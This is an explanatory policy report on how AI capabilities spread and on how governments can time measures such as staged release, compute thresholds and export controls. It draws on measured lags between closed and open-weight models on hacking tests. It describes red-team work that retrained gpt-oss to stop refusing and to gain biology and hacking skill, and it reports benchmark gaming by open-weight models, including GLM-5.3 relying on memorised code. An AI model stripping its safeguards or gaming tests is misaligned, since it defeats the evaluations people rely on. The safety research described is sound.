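# How the spread of highly capable AI changes which governance measures work, and when to adopt them

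## What it means for a capability to spread, and which policies it affects

The spread (or diffusion) of an AI capability is the growth in the number of actors who can use it. An ability such as finding and exploiting software flaws without human help usually appears first in a model that one company built at great expense and keeps on its own servers. Other developers then develop the same ability, some of them publish their models for download, and the cost falls until a small firm or one person can afford it. Many proposals for governing AI are designed for the earliest stage, when a government has only a handful of companies to deal with. Whether such a proposal is still worth adopting depends on how far the capability has spread and by which route.

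### Weights, compute, and the gap between training and running

Current AI models consist of layers of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between units is set by a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the model and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). In post-training, they refine the model for particular tasks, using less computing power and more human labour. A leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. Computing power is called compute and is measured in chips or arithmetic operations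 (FLOP).

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Anyone who obtains the weights can therefore use the model without the chips needed to train it. Chips still matter afterwards, because newer "reasoning" models give better answers when they compute for longer, and an actor with eight GPUs will get fewer and slower answers than one with eight thousand.

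A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps private. Users send requests to servers run by the developer or a partner, and the developer can log those requests, refuse some of them, suspend an account or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, modify and run where the developer can't see how they are used. Few such models are "open source" in the strict sense, since most developers hold back the training code and data. According to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026), most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, among them GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Open-weight models vary widely in the hardware they need, but OpenAI's gpt-oss models of 2025 need relatively little. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that the larger one runs on a single 80-gigabyte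 GPU and the smaller one in 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

### Five routes by which a capability spreads

| Route | Who gains the capability | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Open publication of weights | Anyone with the hardware to run the model | No |
| Independent replication | Rival developers first, then smaller firms, eventually individuals | No, though limits on chips can slow it |
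| Distillation | Developers who can query a stronger model and have compute of their own | In part: the provider can stop the queries, but the new model remains |
| Theft or leak | A state, criminal group or rival; everyone, if the weights go online | Perhaps, while very few people hold copies |
| Cheaper hosted access | Anyone who can open an account and pay | Yes for a closed model; hardly for an open-weight one, which another host can offer |

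Publishing a model's weights spreads its capabilities to the most people at once. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, lists the precedents: OpenAI first withheld its language model GPT-2 and then released it in 2019, the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion became public in 2022, and Mixtral was released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, in 2023. Hosting sites can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier for casual misusers, but a motivated user will find a copy elsewhere. The developer also cannot push a fix to existing copies, so a flaw found after release stays in every copy whose owner does not update it.

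Other developers can replicate a capability without the first developer's cooperation. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the mechanism with a formula. An investment of *i* dollars buys *f*ₕ(*i*) operations, which yield a model of performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Better chips raise *f*ₕ and better algorithms raise *f*ₐ, so the same performance costs less each year. In an old, small-scale example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test set, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. For recent systems, Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. A training run that takes 10,000 GPUs today would take about 370 of the same chips in three years at the slowest rate, or about 170 in one year at the fastest.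 The estimates vary widely, but even the slowest rate is fast compared with the pace of legislation.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model is disputed. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The allegation comes from a competitor, and Moonshot denies that distillation produced the gains in its Kimi K3, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

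Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records and concluded that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model but cannot reproduce a leading model in full or remove the need for advanced compute (The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom Lin quotes, says that blocking distillation mainly slows the post-training behind interim releases, while pre-training a new flagship model depends on chips.

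Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers. The weights of Meta's Llama did leak, however, and circulated by torrent in 2023. Barnett says that authorities might still be able to intervene if only a limited group holds the weights, but that they would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy.

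Hosted access is the mildest way for a capability to spread, because users can reach the model only through its provider. The price of access still matters. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic now face cheaper rivals from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, which customers can also host themselves. A user suspended by one provider can therefore switch to another model, if that model has the same capability.

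These routes run in parallel, and Commey shows that closing one lengthens the expected wait for an adequate substitute while the others stay open. Suppose that each route has a constant chance per year of delivering a substitute (its rate, λ) and that the routes are independent. The expected wait is then one divided by the sum of the rates. If three routes would each take three years on average, the expected wait with all three open is one year, and a government that completely shuts one extends it to eighteen months. Real routes are not independent (a published training method helps both replicators and distillers), so the sum is only a guide.

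The wait also differs between actors. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group may be able to steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through intermediaries. A small organisation defending its own computers often cannot do any of these, so a restriction meant for attackers may delay the organisation longer than it delays them.

### Four policies that suppose few holders

Staged release means opening a model to a small group first and to others later. GPT-2 is the standard example. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that Anthropic more recently kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and gave it to selected organisations for defensive security work. Staged release assumes that nobody else will offer an equal model to the public before the first group has used its head start.

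Developer licensing would require a permit to build or release the most capable models. OpenAI told the US Senate in 2023 that it supported licensing or registration, but warned that this would need international coordination to work. The warning reflects an assumption behind licensing, that the regulator knows about, and has legal power over, everyone able to build such a model.

A compute threshold imposes duties on, or bans, training runs that use more than a set number of operations. Barnett says a threshold works only if training advanced models requires large clusters that governments can monitor, and if any model that a developer can train below the threshold is harmless enough to ignore.

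Chip export controls withhold advanced chips from a rival country, on the assumption that its developers cannot get the capability without owning them. Developers can get around this by renting chips abroad, so a US rule in force since 19 November 2026 covers certain overseas data centres that supply large amounts of compute remotely to Chinese companies. The rule may well delay new models. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses its overseas compute entirely. But delaying Moonshot's next flagship does not affect the models it has already published. Whether the rule counts as a success depends on whether it was meant to delay new models or to address those already published.

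### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

The policy researcher Helen Toner draws this distinction most clearly in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Some policies have a frontier target, meaning they concern the most capable systems at any given time, whatever those systems can do. Others have a fixed-capability target, meaning they concern one specific ability, even as the frontier advances. The cost of building the best model keeps rising, but once somebody has reached a given level of ability, the cost of reproducing it drops quickly, often from that of a world-class computing cluster to that of a gaming chip within a couple of years.

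Improvements in efficiency give more people access to a capability and also let the leaders do more. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget, and some capability X that needs a certain level of performance. At first nobody can reach X. As efficiency improves, the large investor gets there, then the company, and finally the individual, by which time the large investor is well past X. They call the falling price of X the access effect, and the increase in what each budget can achieve the performance effect. In practice the leaders' budgets grow too, which widens their lead unless the task has a ceiling. For example, programs already read handwritten digits almost perfectly, so the leaders have little to gain on that task and everyone else catches up.

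Four goals, all of them adapted from Toner's examples, show how the sorting works:

- *Knowing how fast developers are approaching human-level general AI.* This is a frontier target. Only the largest projects matter, and those remain few and conspicuous.
- *Limiting how many countries or companies can build the largest training clusters.* Also a frontier target. Such clusters may hold hundreds of thousands of leading chips, and export controls have a realistic chance of affecting who owns them.
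- *Preventing a novice from hacking the power grid.* This is a fixed-capability target. The grid is no safer because better models exist somewhere, and export controls will not stop anyone from putting eight GPUs in a basement.
- *Preventing someone from making smallpox in a garage.* Fixed as well, for the same reason.

If an ability would still be a worry in five years, when the best models can do far more, the policy's target is fixed, even if only frontier systems have the ability today. Barnett's proposed ban on training above a compute threshold has a fixed target, models that could cause a catastrophe, although it looks like frontier policy. He therefore has to add restrictions on research into better algorithms, because better algorithms would otherwise reduce the compute needed to train such a model to below the threshold.

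Toner compares the spread of AI capabilities to a world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less uranium every year. Inspectors would at first monitor enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to inspect anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nonproliferation, the strategy of keeping a capability out of most hands, would become both more intrusive and less effective.

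This does not make frontier measures worthless against misuse. New dangerous abilities will mostly appear first at the largest developers, so Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, expect oversight of those developers to address the most severe risks "at least for a time". For a fixed-capability target, then, a measure of this kind has an expiry date, and a decision-maker has to work through five questions in order:

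1. How long until the capability spreads? The usual measure is the lag between its first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. For hacking ability, Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute of four to seven months.
2. What harm would that add? The quantity of interest is marginal risk, the harm beyond what people could already do with existing tools.
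3. Which controls buy time, against which actors, and how much?
4. What should governments and companies do with the time? Toner's answer is to prepare defences during what she calls the adaptation buffer, between a clear forecast of the capability and its wide availability.
5. When should they start? Every measure has a lead time, from the decision to adopt it until it works. If a defence takes eighteen months to build and the lag is six, work on it has to begin a year before the capability first appears anywhere.

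## Estimating how long a capability stays in few hands

There are two ways to estimate how long a capability will take to spread. One is to calculate when falling training costs will let more developers build it. The other is to assume it will take about as long as earlier capabilities took to appear in an open-weight model. The cost calculation explains why capabilities spread, but its results depend so much on how fast costs are assumed to fall that it is a poor way to predict dates. Past lags give better estimates, though published figures range from three to ten months, partly because they measure different things.

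### Why the leaders can stay ahead while old capabilities spread

Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance from capability. Performance is what a test measures directly, such as a model's error in predicting the next word, while capability is what the model can do in the world, such as solving coding problems. Performance improves smoothly as a developer adds compute, but a capability may appear abruptly once performance passes some threshold. A cost curve alone is therefore not enough to predict when a new capability will appear.

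On a graph of performance against dollars invested in training compute, cheaper chips and better algorithms shift the whole curve. The access effect is the horizontal size of that shift, or how much less investment a given performance requires. The performance effect is the vertical size, or how much more performance a given investment produces. Because large developers benefit from the shift too, cheaper training does not by itself let small developers catch up with them.

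The basic model assumes that every actor's budget stays constant, that every actor benefits equally from each gain in efficiency, and that nobody can use a model somebody else trained. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that none of these assumptions holds in practice. The leaders' budgets have grown, which widens their lead. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. The leaders also widen their lead by keeping their best methods to themselves. OpenAI described the design and training data of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4, so other developers have to wait for leaks, hire away staff or rediscover the methods.

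Dropping the assumption that everyone trains their own model has the opposite effect, because people with no training budget can use published weights. For a fixed capability, this matters more than the other two corrections. The relevant date is when some company can build the model and is willing to publish its weights, which may be years before an ordinary user could afford to train anything similar.

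The leaders' own advantage can also disappear. Pilz and colleagues describe two kinds of performance ceiling. At a technical ceiling, the model has extracted everything its training data can teach about the task. They cite Hestness and colleagues (2017), who found such a ceiling only in a simplified experiment and suggested that most applications are still far from it. At a practical ceiling, performance still rises but nobody benefits. For example, recognising rare words doesn't improve a voice-controlled device that has a fixed list of commands. Near either ceiling, smaller developers catch up. Steeply diminishing returns to compute would have much the same result, as would a shortage of training data if a smaller developer held the data that the leaders lacked.

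Some capabilities need so little compute that large developers never get a head start. The protein-structure model AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ operations to train, which Pilz and colleagues put at three orders of magnitude fewer than GPT-3. A university group could train a specialised biological model of that size and might publish it the same day. An estimate that assumes a closed model comes first and an open one follows would not apply to such a case.

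### What falling training costs imply

If a capability costs *C* dollars to train today and the cost falls by a factor of *r* every year, then after *t* years it costs *C*/*r*ᵗ. The time until it fits a budget of *B* dollars is ln(*C*/*B*)/ln *r*. For a capability that costs $100 million today:

| Annual fall in cost | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
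| 3x | $33 million | $11 million | 4.2 years |
| 6x | $17 million | $2.8 million | 2.6 years |
| 16x | $6 million | $0.4 million | 1.7 years |

All three rates lie within Barnett's range of 3 to 60. The highest isn't extreme, since the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 13. The table holds chip prices constant. Pilz and colleagues report that the performance per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued, the two-year costs would be half those in the table.

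The slow rate is supported by the most historical data. Between 2012 and 2022, the compute needed to reach a set accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months, falling by a factor of 2.5 a year. Multiplying this by the improvement in chips gives a fall in cost of 3.6 times a year. The price of the ImageNet classifier fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year between 2017 and 2021. For language models, the company Mosaic claimed in 2022 to match GPT-3 for a tenth of what it cost two years earlier, a fall of 3.2 times a year. The agreement between these figures is reassuring, but the systems are old, and Mosaic was advertising its own service.

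Some estimates are much higher partly because they compare different developers as well as different dates. For example, on the general ability index compiled by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 was trained on roughly 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, though it labels that figure speculative. Less than six months later, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 with about an eleventh of the compute. Extrapolated to a full year, this implies that the compute needed for a similar score falls by a factor of more than 150. But Alibaba had already reached 145.8 with an even smaller training run in July 2025, before GPT-5 came out. Most of the gap in compute therefore reflects differences between companies rather than progress between August and January.

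A follower also has advantages besides better algorithms in the narrow sense. It knows that the result is achievable, it can copy whatever the leader has published, and it may distil a stronger model. Estimates of how fast the science of training improves should exclude these savings, but forecasts of when a capability will spread should include them and so lean towards the higher rates.

Even at the higher rates, costs don't fall fast enough for a poorly funded developer to catch up within the lags that researchers observe. After four months, a $100 million capability still costs about $69 million at the slow rate and $40 million at the fast one. Companies that publish rival models this quickly must be well funded, much more efficient than the leader, or helped by distillation. How long a capability stays in few hands therefore depends at least as much on how many such companies there are,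 and how willing they are to keep publishing, as on how fast costs fall.

### The measured lags

The four-to-seven-month estimate for hacking ability comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested one Chinese model for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Epoch AI has an index of hacking ability as well as its general index, and the latest hacking result appears in its *Open-weight models*. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, made another estimate from 291 hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

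| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight models compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 on average |
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 6 |
| AISI | Hacking | Releases of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2; DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4; 5 |
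| AISI | Hacking, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | Open models as a group | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (result of October 2026) | 6 to 7 |

Epoch calculates its general lag for each day. It takes the best open-weight model available that day and finds the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the number of days between the two dates, so it grows by one each day until somebody publishes a stronger open-weight model. Because the models' scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times on random resamples of the results from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. It counts the open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples.

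That rule is generous. Kimi K2.6, published on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so by score alone Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind when it came out. Epoch says that requiring a strictly higher score would raise its average lag from four months to six. It also reports an average gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The choice of matching rule changes the estimate by more than the rise from three months to four, so that rise deserves little weight.

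AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems that a data analyst with no security training could solve to a few that require over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older.

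AISI's other tests are simulated company networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. The best known, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with the older Opus 4.5. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer networks, and can't tell whether a stalled model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or loses track of a long task. But the longer test is more relevant to whether an attacker could leave a model to work alone.

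CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking, using different tasks. It downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers, and combined the benchmark results using item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of tasks and the ability of models on one scale. On that scale, GLM-5.2's general ability matched that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. The agreement between two government laboratories on hacking is good evidence that the four-month gap was real, at least for self-contained tasks.

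The two institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it clearly better than GLM-5.2 and clearly worse than the leading American models. ExploitBench tests whether a model can build attacks on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

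In "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leaders, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. The institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone gives it initial access. They called the assessment preliminary, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability only on ExploitBench. ExploitBench scores also depend on the test set-up, and CAISI's own report on GLM-5.2 had given that model 21%.

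The measurements do not clearly show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI's lag shortened between 2025 and mid-2026, Epoch's general lag lengthened slightly, and Epoch's October figure for hacking is at the long end of AISI's range. Epoch's hacking index combines about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test the ability to develop exploits, so it covers a narrower skill than AISI's tasks do. Four to seven months is a reasonable planning figure for hacking, but the lag can change.

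### What can make a measured lag misleading

The tests understate what a determined user could do with an open-weight model, for several reasons. AISI made no special effort to maximise the models' performance, and says its set-up probably underestimates their maximum ability slightly. Anyone who downloads a model can spend months adjusting the prompts, adding tools or retraining it. Users can also remove a model's safeguards, although these hardly affected AISI's tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, the testers asked again.

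The token limit can matter more than the lag itself. Lyptus measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.3-Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. Lyptus finds that horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the extra tokens were equivalent to about ten months of progress. A model may thus have a capability months before tests with a low token limit reveal it, and a user of an open-weight model who can afford longer runs may have the capability earlier than the published lag suggests.

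A model with a low average score can also succeed occasionally. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten runs, far behind models that succeed six or seven times in ten. But at that rate, someone who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts are less useful if a failure alerts the victim, and AISI's simulated networks impose no penalty for setting off alarms.

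Public benchmarks can make open-weight models look stronger than they are. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. CAISI's scores fit this explanation. GLM-5.2 was six percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, but 36 points behind on PortBench, a private test of translating programs into another language. PortBench may measure a harder skill, so tuning to public tests may not fully explain why the gap is larger there.

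Z.ai had placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, which implied a lag of at most two months, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Memorised answers cause a related problem. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in one test of GLM-5.3, code recalled from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that reviewers examined.

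A test can also be too easy to show any lag. On three sets of competition mathematics, GLM-5.2 and the leading closed models all scored between 95% and 100%, and GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's Mythos Preview on one of them. Scores this close to the maximum don't show whether the ability to do harder mathematics has spread.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, makes it risky to assume that the lag for one capability applies to another. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks but poorly at hacking. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so outputs collected from Fable would contain few examples of advanced hacking.

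The explanation is plausible but unproven. Moonshot disputes that distillation produced the gains, and a company that had put less effort into hacking ability would get similar scores. GLM-5.2 shows the opposite pattern in CAISI's tests, lagging less in hacking than in general ability. A general index can therefore overstate or understate the lag for a particular capability, so a forecaster needs a measurement of that capability.

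Jumps at the frontier are a harder problem, because a lag in months doesn't measure their size. If the best open-weight model in April matches the closed frontier of the previous December, its lag is four months whether April's newest closed model is slightly or vastly better than December's. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a tracker, reports the lag in months separately from the gap in capability. On the general index it uses, GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model had already scored 60.

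Lags can also be measured only for levels that open-weight models have already reached, so the averages leave out the levels that are taking longest to reach and are biased downwards. AISI warns that its result does not predict when open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models of April 2026 that brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. A large jump might take longer to copy because it needs a bigger training run, or it might come from a method that others can copy quickly once they know it works, and the earlier lags are not enough to tell which.

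Finally, a user who downloads a model needs hardware to run it. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre GPUs, which few individuals own but many can rent. Price is not much of an obstacle. AISI estimates that, at advertised rates, a 100-million-token attack on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. But a user who rents depends on a provider, who can ask for identification or close the account.

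Epoch AI separately estimates that someone at home with a single top gaming GPU, costing under $2,500, can run models that match the general frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch adds that the real delay may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. The estimate dates from August 2025, and Epoch's listed research on open-weight models up to October 2026 contains no newer one. It covers general ability, and nobody has shown that advanced hacking ability reaches gaming GPUs as quickly.

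### From a first appearance to a range of arrival dates

A forecaster can combine these findings as follows.

1. *Define the capability as a test with a pass mark.* "Completes a 32-step attack on an undefended network at least once in ten runs of 100 million tokens" is a usable definition, and "advanced hacking" is not. The success rate and the token budget belong in the definition because changing either can move the date by months.
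2. *Date the first closed model that passes.* The published lags run from one release to another. If a developer discloses that an internal model passed earlier, its release date is still the one to use with these lags, and the time before release is extra warning for anyone who was told.
3. *Choose lags for the same kind of ability.* For hacking, the recent range is four to seven months and the older one six to ten. For an ability that nobody has tracked, the general index is the fallback, with a wider range.
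4. *Add an early and a late case.* Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, but by as little as four and as much as fourteen. The comparison includes closed Chinese models, so it is only a stand-in for the open-weight lag, but it shows how far single cases can be from an average.
5. *Decide which actor matters.* A group that can rent servers has the capability as soon as the weights are public. A person limited to a gaming GPU may have to wait longer.

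Suppose that a closed model first passes the test on 1 January 2027:

| Basis for the estimate | Lag | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Early case: Epoch's general average for 2023–2025 | 3 months | April 2027 |
| AISI's hacking range for mid-2026 | 4–7 months | May to August 2027 |
| AISI's hacking range for most of 2025 | 6–10 months | July to November 2027 |
| Late case: longest gap between Chinese and American models | 14 months | March 2028 |
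| On one gaming GPU, general ability | 6–12 months | July 2027 to January 2028 |

May to August is the best single range for a hacking capability, and April 2027 to March 2028 is the range to plan within. Neither is a confidence interval, because AISI's figures of four and seven months come from two different kinds of test. The true date could fall outside both ranges if the closed model is a large jump in capability or if the companies that now publish their models' weights stop doing so.

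Two cases from 2026 suggest how far such a forecast can miss. AISI's 2025 range would have put an open-weight match for Opus 4.6, released in February, between August and December. GLM-5.2 matched it on the short tasks in June, two months before the range began. For Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the same method gives May to September 2026, and GLM-5.2 matched it on the simulated networks in June, within that range. Two cases are too few to calibrate the method, but the early match is a reason not to treat the lower end of a measured range as the earliest possible date.

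The forecast should change whenever a developer publishes a strong open-weight model, whether or not that model passes the test. If *F*(*t*) is the forecaster's probability that the capability arrives within *t* months, and it has not arrived after *m* months, the probability that it arrives by month *t* becomes (*F*(*t*) − *F*(*m*))/(1 − *F*(*m*)). For example, a forecaster might start with a 50% chance of arrival within six months and 90% within twelve. If no model passes in the first six months, the chance that one does in the next six is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 80%. A model that almost passes should raise that figure. If the newest open-weight models still score far below the pass mark, as Kimi K3 did on ExploitBench, the forecaster has reason to lower it.

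## Judging how much harm wider access would add

Whether to delay a capability depends on how much harm its release would add, as well as on when it will reach the public. This added harm, called marginal risk, is the usual measure because a delay gains little if attackers can already do the same thing with existing tools. Marginal risk works well for judging a single release, but a long series of releases can add up to a large increase in risk even if each one looks harmless. The decision also depends on what defenders can do in response, and they can usually repair software much faster than they can protect people from a virus.

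### The steps of a marginal-risk analysis

The standard method comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, who adapted it from threat modelling in computer security. Several of them had already recommended thinking in terms of marginal risk in a policy brief, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). The analysis has six steps:

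1. *Name the threat.* Who would attack, with what resources, and how? "Cyber risk" is too broad, because finding flaws in software and writing malware need separate analyses.
2. *Describe the existing risk.* What can these attackers already do without open-weight models?
3. *Describe the existing defences.* These may be technical, such as spam filters, or legal, such as criminal penalties.
4. *Estimate what the model adds.* This requires a stated comparison, which may be an internet search, an older open-weight model or a closed model.
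5. *Estimate how easily new defences can follow.* The model itself may help to build them.
6. *State the assumptions and the uncertainty.*

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those studies alone therefore could not show that open models had increased the risks, though this did not prove that the risks were small.

Kapoor and colleagues reached different conclusions in their two worked examples. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws. They knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model, attackers already had free tools, and defenders could use the same tools. They judged the marginal risk considerable for faked sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made the abuse possible, but open image models let people with no skill do it on a phone or laptop, and victims had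 already come forward. Social media platforms could remove the images, but nobody could withdraw the models.

The conclusion about software flaws needs revisiting. It was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. In early 2024 there was little evidence against these assumptions. Kimi K3's results since then show that an open-weight model can sometimes complete a simulated network attack. The method still works, but its fourth step must be repeated as models improve.

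Estimates of how much harm wider access would add often depend on what it is compared with. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that University of Cambridge researchers found Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, partly for weapons engineering. Analysts will overstate what one more open-weight model adds if they assume that such a group has no AI, and understate it if they treat closed and open models as equivalent, because a provider can still suspend a closed model's users.

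The comparison may also change even if a developer withholds its model. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test, built with the non-profit SecureBio, of whether AI agents can recreate specialised biology models from limited public information. If they can, outsiders will gain some of what the developer withheld.

Kapoor and colleagues do not offer their method as a complete guide to release decisions. It does not weigh benefits against risks or account for the downsides of withholding a model, and it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. It also has a weakness when many developers use it in turn.

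### The moving baseline

Suppose the risk of some catastrophe is 1% a year, and ten companies publish models one after another, each adding 0.2 percentage points. The first release raises the risk from 1% to 1.2%, an increase of 20%. The tenth raises it from 2.8% to 3%, an increase of only 7%. Every company can truthfully say that its model adds little to what is already available, and the later ones can say so more convincingly, yet together the ten releases triple the yearly risk. The chance of at least one catastrophe over a decade is about 10% if the risk is 1% a year, and about 26% if it is 3%.

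This happens because each published model becomes one of the "existing tools" in the next analysis. One remedy is to also measure the total increase since a fixed date and set a ceiling on it. With a ceiling of 2%, the fifth release would reach it and the sixth would exceed it.

But the sixth company could fairly object that it adds no more risk than each of the first five did. And if its model only duplicates one that is already public, blocking it may not reduce the risk at all. A company can therefore sensibly base its own decision on marginal risk, but a government has to plan around the total instead. It has to begin building defences well before the total reaches the ceiling, because it can't withdraw the earlier models.

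OpenAI faced this problem when it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as possible, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Developers had usually reported how often an open-weight model refused harmful requests, but that figure means little when anyone can retrain the model. The team assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

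The researchers first used reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards desired outputs, to make the model comply with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. They then trained it separately in biology and hacking. For biology, they taught it to research questions with a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory procedures containing errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For hacking, they used 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find hidden text.

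The comparison group was three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", its label for models that could, among other things, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

- *Biology, OpenAI's tests.* The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and lost on the others. It was generally the strongest open-weight model. But when gpt-oss had no browser, another open-weight model already scored at or near its level on most tests.
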